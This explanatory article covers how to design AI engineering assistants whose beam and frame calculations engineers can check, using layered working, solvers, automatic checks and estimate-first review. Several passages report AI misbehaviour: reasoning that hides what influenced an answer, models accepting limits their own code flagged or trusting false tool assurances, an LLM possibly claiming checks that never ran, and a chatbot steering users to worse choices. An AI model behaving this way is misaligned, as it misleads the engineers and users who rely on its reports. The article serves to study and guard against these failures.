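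Suppose first that the engineer sees only the verdict, "Pass, 82%". It looks plausible because many sensible designs use about that much of a beam's capacity. To find the error, the engineer has to look up the loads, span and capacity and redo the calculation. This takes a few minutes for one beam, but few people would do it for 200.

Suppose the assistant writes: "The beam carries a total load of 10 kN/m over a span of 6 m. This produces a maximum bending moment of 45 kNm, which is comfortably within the capacity of 55 kNm, so the beam is adequate." The arithmetic is correct, but the assistant has left out the load factors. An engineer can find this error only by noticing that the paragraph doesn't mention them. The figure of 10 kN/m looks plausible because engineers use unfactored loads when they check how far a beam sags. The error would be even harder to catch if the assistant added that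 the loads were "combined in accordance with EN 1990", because the paragraph would then describe a step that the assistant had skipped.

The line-by-line version shows the error as "1.0 and 1.0", which an engineer who uses these factors every week can spot without calculating anything. They can also easily see that the beam fails. The smaller factor is 1.35, so any beam that uses more than 1/1.35 = 74% of its capacity under unfactored load will fail once the factors are applied.

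This works only if the format always has a line for load factors. An assistant that chooses its own lines could leave that one out, and the engineer would again have to notice something missing. So it is better for the tool maker to decide which lines each type of calculation includes.

Line-by-line working can still contain a wrong input, which an engineer is more likely to catch if the working shows where it came from. For example, a variable load of 6 kN/m might come from 2.5 kN/m² on a strip of floor 2.4 m wide. An engineer who knows that the beams are 3.6 m apart will see from the strip width that the load should be 9 kN/m, but probably won't if the working gives only "6 kN/m". The working also needs to include assumptions. A slender steel beam may resist 55 kNm only if the floor stops its top edge from buckling sideways, and the engineer can check that against the drawings only if the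 working states it.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared formats in an experiment with school maths. Each of 125 participants reviewed ten solutions, most of which contained seeded errors, and had to find the faulty step. The format made a clear difference:

| Format | Error detection rate | Time per question |
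|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted steps, one at a time | 80.6% | 60 s |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 60 s |
| Diagram linking the values | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The three interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and gave each variable its own colour, so it is unclear which feature helped. In the pool, 450 of the 500 solutions were wrong, but an engineer who reviews mostly correct work has less reason to keep looking for errors.

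### Executed calculations and written reasoning

An LLM can write the lines of the beam calculation as text, including the numbers, or it can write a script or fill in a spreadsheet that ordinary software then runs, with the report taking its numbers from that run. The two may look identical on the page, so a tool should label which method it used.

An engineer can check an executed calculation by rerunning it with a different input. If they change the span of the beam from 6 m to 7 m, the moment should rise from 64.8 to 88.2 kNm, and if it doesn't, the script has an error. They can't rerun working written as text. They can ask the model again, but it may produce different working.

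A calculation can run without errors on invented inputs, and the model may ignore its result. In Yang and Wang's tests, Opus 5 often accepted a load or speed above the limit its own code had printed. The script should also compare the load or speed with the limit and print "pass" or "fail", so that the model does not write the verdict itself.

Text that a model writes to justify an answer may also be unfaithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's underlying computation. She separates this from plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). An explanation can be very plausible without being faithful.

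Researchers often test faithfulness by putting a hint about the answer into the prompt. If the model follows the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies in which models frequently did this. It also describes a 2026 finding that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, which is presumably more common in long calculations than in simple questions.

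How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint and on which part of the output is checked. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 87.5% of the "thinking" texts that models write before they answer acknowledged a hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Those figures come from a keyword search, which is a crude way to detect an acknowledgement, but someone who reads only the answer probably still learns less about what influenced it.

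An engineer's request can easily contain a hint. If the engineer mentions that the client would like to keep the existing beam, the assistant might choose assumptions that favour keeping it and give some other reason for them.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer. This seems right for the beam's bending moment, because if each line of the calculation is correct, it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. The argument is less reassuring for choices that a calculation can't settle, such as whether a support can really rotate. The engineer should check such a choice against the drawings and the site, and give little weight to the model's stated reason.

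Zhu and colleagues found that neither rephrasing a justification nor adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. In maths, comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewriting the justification to expose any inconsistencies did help. The raters in these tests were AI models, whose judgements had agreed moderately well with the students'. A tool that shows where two attempts disagree gives the engineer new information and a place to start checking.

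### Long working and layers of detail

Complete working can be too long to read. If an assistant checks 200 beams and shows eight lines for each, the engineer gets 1,600 lines and will probably skim them. A tool that prints everything may therefore help the engineer no more than one that prints only "pass". *ReTrace* (2025) describes the same difficulty with the raw reasoning of LLMs, which participants found demanding to verify until they had a structured view of it.

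The usual approach is to present the working in layers. The first layer might show the result, the governing load case and the main assumptions. The full calculation would be one click below, with the script and solver files below that. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in clinical settings in which layered explanations reduced overload and supported appropriate reliance.

However, people may stop at the first layer. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 83% of participants without a written explanation opened all the source documents, compared with 55–57% of those who had one. The researchers suggest that the explanation often seemed sufficient. Graphics can have a similar effect. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) placed too much trust in wrong LLM outputs that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

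A designer should therefore assume that many engineers will read only the first layer, so that layer should contain whatever is most likely to expose a serious error. For the 200 beams, that could be a table with one row per beam and columns for the load factors, the assumed supports and the share of capacity used. If 199 rows show "1.35 and 1.5" and one shows "1.0 and 1.0", the engineer can find the faulty beam by scanning one column. If the assistant omitted the factors on every beam, no row would stand out, so the heading of the load factor column should also give the values the standard requires.

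## Solvers and automatic checks behind the assistant

An assistant can leave the calculation to a solver and use fixed rules to test the result before the engineer sees it. The LLM still reads the request and prepares the inputs, but it does not produce the numbers or decide whether they pass. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an LLM proposes changes to a building's structure and a physics program accepts or rejects each design. When they had an LLM make that decision instead and changed nothing else, 58.43% of the designs it accepted broke the limits.

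### From a request to a tested result

For the 6 m beam in the previous section, such a tool could work like this:

1. The engineer describes the beam and its loads in words.
2. The LLM turns the description into structured data: a span of 6 m, a support at each end, a permanent load of 4 kN/m and a variable load of 6 kN/m. It asks about anything missing.
3. Fixed rules test the data, for example that every number has a unit and that the beam has enough supports.
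4. The tool draws the beam with its supports and loads, and the engineer confirms the drawing.
5. Ordinary software combines the loads, and the solver calculates the support reactions, bending moments and deflection.
6. Fixed rules test these results.
7. If a test fails, the tool sends the details to the LLM for a revision, or stops and shows the engineer the failure.

The second step is a weak point, because a solver will run on any complete set of inputs. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), LLM agents reached over 80% accuracy on every test problem. The remaining errors arose when an agent had to match material properties to components in a long description. A model with the properties of two members swapped can still run without an error message. The agents' scripts open in the analysis program SAP2000, where an engineer can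 see which members each load acts on and correct the model before running it.

*VFEAgent* (2026) also tests the script itself. A program inspects the LLM's code before it runs, another LLM agent suggests repairs if the code crashes, and a fixed procedure serves as a fallback. These steps make the script more likely to run, but it may still describe the wrong structure.

### What each check catches and misses

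The table applies common checks to the faulty version of the beam calculation, in which the assistant left out the load factors.

| Check | What the program compares | Error it can catch | Result for the faulty beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The unit of each number with the unit the formula needs | A length in a field for a force | Pass |
| Equilibrium | The total load with the total support reaction | A load that never reached the solver | Pass: 60 kN applied, 30 kN at each support |
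| Bounds | The result with a plausible range | A misplaced decimal point | Pass: 45 kNm is plausible |
| Code limit | The bending moment with the capacity | A beam that is too weak | Pass: 45 kNm is below 55 kNm |
| Load combination | The load factors with those in the standard | Missing or wrong factors | Fail: 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Mesh | Results from a coarse and a fine mesh | Pieces too large for an accurate result | Pass: no change |
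| Sensitivity | Results under two different assumptions | Dependence on a doubtful assumption | Depends on the assumption |
| Hand formula | The solver's moment with *wL*²/8 | A fault in the solver model | Depends on where *w* comes from |

The equilibrium check passes because the supports balance the load that the solver received. With the right factors, the load would be 14.4 × 6 = 86.4 kN and each support would carry 43.2 kN, which also balances. The check is more useful if the program calculates the expected total from the original request, since it can then reveal a load that the script dropped or applied twice.

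The hand formula has the same weakness. If the program takes *w* = 10 kN/m from the assistant's working, it gets 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kNm, which matches the solver's result. If it starts from the 4 and 6 kN/m in the request and applies the factors itself, it gets 64.8 kNm, which exposes the error. A simple check with its own inputs can therefore catch errors that a sophisticated check misses when it reuses the assistant's inputs.

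In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs produced input files for three programs (OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS). An engineer can compare the programs' results, which can reveal a faulty solver or a badly translated file, but not a span that the LLM misread before it wrote the files.

Sensitivity tests come closest to detecting a modelling error. The beam calculation assumes that the ends can rotate freely. If the supports hold the ends rigidly instead, the largest moment in the beam is *wL*²/12 = 14.4 × 6²/12 = 43.2 kNm, and the beam goes from failing at 118% of its capacity to passing at 79%. But each support must then resist 43.2 kNm, which nobody has designed it for. The test shows that the result depends on how the ends are held, but the engineer needs to look at the connection drawings to find out which assumption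 is right.

Neither the equilibrium check nor the load combination rule would have caught the problem with the concrete wall in CROSS's Report 886. Replacing the wall with a plain load in a sensitivity test would have changed the slab's results considerably, but someone would have had to treat the wall's stiffness as an assumption worth varying.

### A loop that repairs designs until they pass

In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (August 2026) measured what happens when an LLM gets feedback from a verifier on which limits its design violates. They used 44 tasks: 12 simple beams on two supports, 8 cantilevers (beams fixed at one end), 9 beams over several spans, 6 trusses and 9 frames of two to four storeys. The LLM, DeepSeek V4, chose the dimensions and materials.

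The verifier had three parts:

- Ten benchmark problems tested the solver. Its results had to be within 1% of an exact solution, or within 2–3% of a separate program, ANSYS, where no simple solution was available.
- Before each analysis, a program confirmed that the model had nodes, loads and at least one restraint against movement. The tool also drew the structure for the user to confirm.
- After each analysis, rules compared the results with limits. A simple beam could sag by at most 1/250 of its span, for example, and stresses had to stay within the strength of the material. Compression members in trusses also had to meet a slenderness limit.

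When a design broke a limit, the LLM received the calculated value, the limit, the amount by which the value exceeded it and an instruction for fixing the problem. If a deflection was 21% over the limit, for example, the LLM was told to deepen the section or raise the material grade. Raising the grade would do little for a steel beam, because stronger steel is no stiffer, but the next analysis would show that the beam still sagged too much. The tool repeated this cycle of repair and analysis up to ten times. A second loop then tried to improve designs that passed but scored poorly on qualities such as safety or economy.

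| Structure | Designs that complied without the loops | Designs that complied with the loops |
|---|---|---|
| Simple beams | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilevers | 100% | 100% |
| Beams over several spans | 55.6% | 100% |
| Trusses | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Without the loops, a single prompt to the LLM, one agent with all the tools and a team of five agents all reached 56.8%. Adding agents did not help, but feedback from the verifier did. On a subset of nine tasks, compliance fell from 100% to 71.1% when Luo and colleagues removed the repair loop. Each figure for the full workflow comes from 440 runs, but these were ten repeats of 44 tasks with almost no randomness in the LLM's output, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 440 different tasks would be.

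The most important caveat is that a design counted as compliant if the verifier found no violation, and the same verifier had already told the LLM what to change. The 98.6% compliance rate is useful evidence that the loop can satisfy these limits, but it does not show that the designs are safe. The structures were all flat and linear-elastic, meaning that they deform in proportion to the load and spring back when it is removed. The loop kept the span, loads and layout fixed, so a design with a wrong load or an unsuitable arrangement of members could still comply. Scripts also answered the requests for confirmation automatically, so nobody looked at the drawings that were supposed to reveal misread dimensions.

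The smallest safety factor (roughly, strength divided by load effect) in each design fell from about 10.4 to 6.7 on average, while material use fell by about 5.8%. Luo and colleagues see this as removing waste. An average of 6.7 is still generous, but it doesn't show the weakest design's safety factor. Spare strength can also protect people from errors that no check covers, so a loop that trims every design towards the limits it tests may remove some of that protection.

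Jiang and colleagues' further tests of the designs from their own loop fit this concern. With the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91% of answers passed the checks inside the loop, but only 61% passed a later simulation with recorded earthquakes, 70% passed a wind simulation and 36% passed everything. Their search picks the smallest column that satisfies the checks, which probably leaves little margin for a different test. Fewer than half of the answers met the rule that a beam's clear span should be at least four times its depth, which the researchers had left out of the loop in these runs to measure the gap. Checking that rule needs no solver, so a tool maker could add it with very little effort.

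Six of the 440 runs in the Luo study ended with a design that still broke a limit, and all six were frames. The LLM could resize members, but the problem was the frames' layout. The tool marked these designs as failed and kept the remaining violations in the report. A tool that instead returned its last attempt with a neat summary would hide the designs that most need an engineer's attention.

### DUCTILE at an aerospace manufacturer

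The beams and frames in the Luo study came from clean descriptions, but engineers often receive data in a form their software doesn't expect. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (March 2026) described an assistant for that situation in *DUCTILE* and tested it at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine components and employs Pradas-Gómez.

An LLM agent reads the company's written procedure, inspects the input files, plans the work and writes scripts that call the company's verified tools, which do the engineering calculations. The engineer can inspect every file the agent reads or writes, and remains responsible for approving the plan and the results.

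The task was to prepare loads for a strength analysis of a turbine rear structure, a part at the back of a jet engine. The part itself had not changed, but the engine manufacturer had supplied new loads. They differed from the previous delivery in four ways:

- The file was in the format YAML instead of JSON, so the existing tool could not read it.
- The values were in imperial units instead of SI units.
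- The names of two points on the structure had changed from port and starboard to left and right.
- A separate instruction required a factor of 1.04 on all forces in the *x* direction.

A conventional script would stop at the unfamiliar format, and the new names would make the finite element run fail. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues call the other two changes silent errors, because a script could ignore them and still produce results. If a program reads pounds-force as newtons, every force is too small by a factor of about 4.4, which a bounds check might catch. A missing factor of 1.04 makes the forces only about 4% too small. This error would pass an equilibrium check based on the same loads, and most hand estimates are too rough to reveal it.

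Two engineers did the task with the agent. Engineer 1 was familiar with such agents and asked for a plan. The agent found all four changes and proposed seven steps, which the engineer approved. After the agent finished, the engineer inspected the script and the output files. Engineer 2 had not worked with agents before and asked for one step at a time, starting with a single load case and checking each result before continuing. Both ended up with the same correct files.

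Pradas-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that two people can't represent engineers in general. The study also had no comparison group working without the agent. More importantly, the agent made no mistake that reached the results, so neither engineer had a wrong result to catch. The study shows that both ways of supervising can work when the agent is right, but it doesn't show which would be better when the agent is wrong.

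The agent also repeated the task ten times without an engineer and succeeded every time. If each run is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of ten successes is *p*¹⁰. This equals 5% when *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74, so ten successes show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that showing a success rate of at least 90% with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and 99% takes 299. All ten runs used the same four changes, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a different change.

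### When the solver or the rule is wrong

DUCTILE's design depends on the verified tools being right. In April 2026, CROSS used the report of wrong steel section data in an analysis program to argue for varied quality assurance. The 6 m beam shows why variety matters. A steel beam's bending capacity is the steel's yield strength multiplied by the beam's plastic modulus, a measure of how well its shape resists bending. A modulus of 200 cm³ and a strength of 275 N/mm² give this beam its capacity of 55 kNm. If the program's database listed 240 cm³ by mistake, the capacity would appear to be 66 kNm, and the beam would pass at 98% even with the correct load factors.

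In this example, the loads balance, the factors are right and the moment matches the hand formula. All three checks pass because they concern the load, and the error is in the strength. Comparing the modulus with the steel manufacturer's table would expose the error, but a second assistant that reads the same database would miss it.

Software companies find such faults too. Bentley's *STAAD.Pro 22.01.00.39* lists serious defects in one version of a structural analysis program. An error in the deflection check for every design code first appeared in build 20.07.00.01 and remained until build 22.03.00.28. An assistant that relied on that check could have approved a beam for the wrong reason. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025) warns that old software may give unsafe results. A tool should therefore record the solver version it ran and check it against the supplier's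 list of known defects.

A load combination rule can be wrong as well. In CROSS's Report 1170, an engineer believed that a widely used program combined roof loads contrary to the European standard and applied some incorrect factors. The program also made it hard to change the combinations by hand. CROSS's expert panel adds that designers should take care when wind lifts a roof. A variable load that pushes down on the roof then helps to hold it in place, so the designer should normally multiply that load by zero. A rule that requires a factor of 1.5 on every variable load would catch the error in the floor beam, but would make this roof look safer than it is.

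### LLMs that trust a tool's assurances

In many assistants, an LLM also reads the results of the checks and explains them to the engineer. The best evidence on whether an LLM notices when a check is wrong comes from computer security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked LLMs to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a static analysis tool, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes contained a false assurance that the code included a necessary safety check, and others a false alarm that the check was missing. The models could have refuted both by reading the code.

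The models were much more likely to accept false assurances than false alarms. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. The largest drop in any model was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Alarms seem to direct the model to the relevant line, where it finds the check, while assurances seem to make it less likely to examine that line.

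When asked in a separate request only to compare the tool's claims with the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Instructions to be sceptical during the main task worked less reliably, and the best of them failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new functions. Checking the claims separately and then showing deepseek-chat which ones the code contradicted raised its accuracy when the tool gave false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but this could have been chance.

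These results may not carry over to structural engineering, and Liu and Gao ran most of the models without extended reasoning. But an LLM given the message "equilibrium check passed" could easily write that the analysis is sound, although the check shows only that the loads balance. A safer tool would show the engineer the check's result without letting the LLM reword it. If the LLM also reviews the structural design, the tool can send it a separate request to test each assurance against the drawings and inputs.

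### Green ticks and unchecked items

A green tick may make engineers check less. To some extent it should, because redoing sound work is under-reliance. None of the studies above measured how engineers respond to ticks. Liu and Gao saw something similar in an LLM in a small preliminary test, which is at best a hint about people. They used 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version. The model classified both versions correctly in 10 pairs without the tool's notes, but in only 5 or 6 when the notes were written as a checklist. After working through the checklist, it classified more functions as safe.

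Suppose that one design in ten contains an error, and that half of these errors concern the loads and half the structural model. Automatic checks that catch every load error reduce the error rate from 10% to 5%, but modelling errors remain as common as before. An engineer who responds by halving the time spent on every part of the review becomes less likely to find them. It would be better to spend less time on load totals and more on the model, and the tool can encourage this by showing what its checks covered.

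The simplest improvement is to print the numbers next to the tick. "Equilibrium: pass" gives the engineer nothing to question, but if the tool also prints "60 kN applied, 30 kN at each support", an engineer who expected an applied load of about 86 kN might notice that the load factors are missing, even though the check passed.

The tool can also list what it did not check. Suppose the assistant replaces the 6 m beam with a stronger one that can resist 75 kNm. Its report could include this table:

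| Item | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Load balance | Checked | 86.4 kN applied, 43.2 kN at each support |
| Load factors | Checked | 1.35 permanent, 1.5 variable |
| Bending strength | Checked | 64.8 of 75 kNm (86%) |
| Deflection | Not checked | The request covered strength only |
| Steel section data | Not checked | From the program's database, with no second source |
| Variable load of 6 kN/m | Not checked | From the request, not compared with the drawings |
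| Ends free to rotate | Assumed | No connection drawing supplied |
| Floor stops the top edge from buckling sideways | Assumed | No floor drawing supplied |

The tool maker should decide which items the list contains, as with the lines of the working. Every item should start as "not checked", and only a program that has run a check should be able to change that. Otherwise the LLM could report a check that never took place.

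The entries also have to be specific. A sentence such as "the engineer must verify all results" applies to every design, so the reader can't tell from it what to check first. Too many trivial items could also discourage engineers. Liu and Gao cite research in which programmers named false alarms as a main reason for not using static analysis tools. The tool could use sensitivity tests to find the items that would change the verdict and list those first.

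Such a list contains only what its maker thought of, and few tool makers would include a blockwork wall that acts as a concrete beam. But a program could list every element that carries load in the model, with its material and depth, so an engineer who knows the building has a chance to notice one that shouldn't be there.

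## Asking the engineer to answer first

A list of unchecked items shows engineers where to look, but they may look less carefully once they have seen a plausible result. A tool can ask for their estimate before it shows its own answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes them think first.

The idea comes partly from medicine, where many diagnostic errors come from bias and faulty reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. To counter these errors, doctors have used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

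Dual-process theory holds that people make most decisions quickly, using rules of thumb, and switch to slow analysis only sometimes, because it takes more effort. On this view, people rarely work through each AI suggestion. They form a general impression of how good the AI is and follow or ignore its suggestions accordingly. They may then take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent without examining what the explanation says. This can happen to experts too, since fast pattern recognition is part of their expertise and sometimes misleads them.

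### Three forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 US adults online and analysed data from 199. They excluded 49 people who often chose ingredients that were not in the picture, and 12 who saw only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't report.

For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

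The experiment compared six versions of the interface:

- **No AI:** participants saw only the photo and the lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestions appeared at once, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each replacement.
- **Uncertainty:** this version added the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure.
- **On demand (forcing):** the suggestion and explanation appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
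- **Update (forcing):** participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait (forcing):** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each participant used two versions and answered 12 scored questions in each, three of which came with a wrong AI suggestion. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove. It combines the two versions that showed suggestions immediately into one group and the three forcing designs into another.

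| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, a useful improvement, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

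Forcing also made no detectable difference to accuracy across all meals. It may have helped when the AI was wrong and hurt slightly when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. This gap is small enough to be noise, but if it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A missed error in a structure usually does much more harm than an unnecessary recalculation, so forcing could still be worthwhile in structural work, but probably not on every calculation.

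The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Jessica Hullman (2022), a computer scientist, argued in a blog post that the effect of simply interrupting people is a useful baseline for judging more elaborate designs. A company testing an estimate-first tool should therefore also test a version that only delays the result. Earlier research cited by Buçinca and colleagues gives some support for answering first. In that research, people made better decisions when they made an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, because seeing it first anchored their judgment.

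Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system, though these differences were not significant. When the system's suggestion was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A tool maker who chooses between designs by user satisfaction may therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

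The benefit also depended on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people in the upper half, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that people in high-stakes fields may find forcing more acceptable because they tend to enjoy effortful thinking. But in Buçinca's experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were the only group who liked and trusted forcing significantly less, so engineers might benefit from an estimate step and still complain about it.

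### Later tests and null results

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing on longer AI outputs. In the study, 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as restructuring the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans. Before giving their final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most critical step failed or changed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

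The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest over-reliance, significantly lower than the "what if" group. But no forcing group differed significantly from the control group, who just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group also had the highest raw accuracy, yet in a statistical model that adjusted for individual differences, its odds of being accurate were less than half the control group's. This is weak support for asking about assumptions, though the question suits engineering, where a modelling error often starts as an unstated assumption. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

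Requiring extra effort from people may weaken a good warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without a warning, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to write a response to the same warning, they followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. The written response had no detectable benefit, though the study doesn't establish that it did harm. Resisting a manipulative chatbot is also a different task from finding a wrong number, so the result may not carry over.

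*AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-person experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) on decisions about mental health emergencies. In it, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice.

Most of these experiments used lay participants and short tasks. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about meals because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mainly evaluated forcing within single sessions. An engineer might take the first ten requests for an estimate seriously but put much less thought into the next hundred.

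Trained professionals can follow bad advice too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups sent the police more often to African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the AI only flagged something about the case without recommending an action. This suggests that professionals also do better when the AI leaves the decision to them, though the study didn't test answering first.

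### Withholding part of the explanation

A tool can also force people to think by giving only a partial explanation, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as leaving out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to reconstruct it. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), in two studies with 264 and 210 participants. People given a partial explanation relied on the AI's wrong suggestions less than people in the baseline condition did, but people given a full explanation relied on them even less.

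This makes sense because someone who has to reconstruct a missing step needs more time to check the answer. The missing step may also be the one that contains the error, such as the line of load factors in the 6 m beam calculation.

It therefore seems better to delay the answer than to hide any working permanently. In an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), summarised in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation and then decided for themselves. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking learned more from this than those who did not. An engineering tool could similarly show the drawing, loads and assumptions but withhold the results until the engineer has made an estimate.

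### An estimate before the result

The workflow might have these steps:

1. The tool shows the drawing, the loads and its assumptions.
2. The engineer enters a range for one important result, such as the largest bending moment, and picks the load case they expect to govern.
3. The tool saves the estimate and then shows its own result with the full working.
4. If the result is within the range and the load cases match, the engineer continues with the usual checks.
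5. If not, the engineer has to find out why before the work proceeds. The cause may be in the estimate, an input, the model or the calculation. If the engineer can't find it, a colleague takes a look.

For the 6 m beam, an engineer might reason that the loads of 4 and 6 kN/m come to 14 or 15 kN/m with load factors. Multiplying by 6²/8 = 4.5 gives a moment of 63 to 68 kNm, so they enter a range of 55 to 75 kNm. The assistant that left out the factors reports 45 kNm. Because this is outside the engineer's range, they have a specific reason to read the working, where they find that both load factors are 1.0. Unlike the automatic bounds check, which accepted 45 kNm, the engineer's range is specific to this beam and comes from a separate calculation.

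The range has to be fairly narrow. A range of 20% either side of the correct 64.8 kNm (52 to 78 kNm) excludes the wrong answer, but a range of 50% either side (32 to 97 kNm) includes it. For simple members, the tool could ask for a narrower range if the upper limit is more than one and a half times the lower. Complicated structures need a wider range, though even a rough estimate can expose an error as large as the one in CROSS's Report 886. Automatic checks are still needed to catch small errors, such as leaving out the factor of 1.04 in the DUCTILE task.

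The governing load case can reveal a fault even when the bending moment is within the range the engineer expected. Suppose the engineer expects wind uplift to govern the design of a light roof, but the tool reports that snow governs. The roof may be heavier than the engineer thought, or the tool may have left out the uplift case.

Disagreement with the assistant is a good moment to ask the engineer for an explanation. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, professionals who had explanations thought for longer when they disagreed with the model. But the result from *AI Watchdog* is a reason to keep the required answer short. The engineer could click the line of working that accounts for the difference and add a few words. A checker can confirm a specific reason such as "I left out the self-weight", but not "engineering judgement". The assistant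 should not offer to draft the reason, because the engineer could also accept that without thinking.

Any extra step is harder to justify under a deadline, so the tool can ask for the estimate while the solver runs, when the engineer would be waiting anyway. If the engineer has already done a hand calculation, the tool should accept its result as the estimate.

People will still find ways around the step, such as typing the same wide range every time, asking another chatbot for a number, or running the calculation in a different program first. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and notes that physicians can develop alert fatigue. A program can detect repeated ranges, but it can't detect whether an engineer thought about an estimate or copied it. Fischer and Schraffenberger note in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted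 Decision-Making?* that no simple method exists for measuring how much thought someone puts into a machine-assisted decision. Asking less often is probably the best protection against habitual clicking.

### When to ask for an estimate

Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. In engineering, the earlier condition for when checking is worthwhile, *c* < *pL*, may help identify those cases. More serious consequences increase the loss *L*, and novelty increases the error probability *p*.

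| | Familiar work | New to the firm or the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor consequences** | No estimate, except for a small random sample | One estimate for each group of similar items |
| **Serious consequences** | Range and governing load case | Range and load case from two engineers, before either sees the result |

To judge how serious a part's failure would be, a firm could start with the three consequence classes that EN 1990 defines for structures. It could then move individual members up a class if they hold up other parts of the building. A transfer slab under a loadbearing wall would count as serious even in an ordinary house.

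Work can be new because of an unusual structural form, an unfamiliar material or a client's new file format. Work done with a new version of the LLM or the solver should also count as new, because earlier experience with the tool may no longer apply.

The firm should set these rules in advance, and ordinary software should apply them where it can. An LLM that mistakes a transfer slab for an ordinary floor would probably also classify it as routine. Without the random sample, engineers might learn to assume that a result is safe when no question appears.

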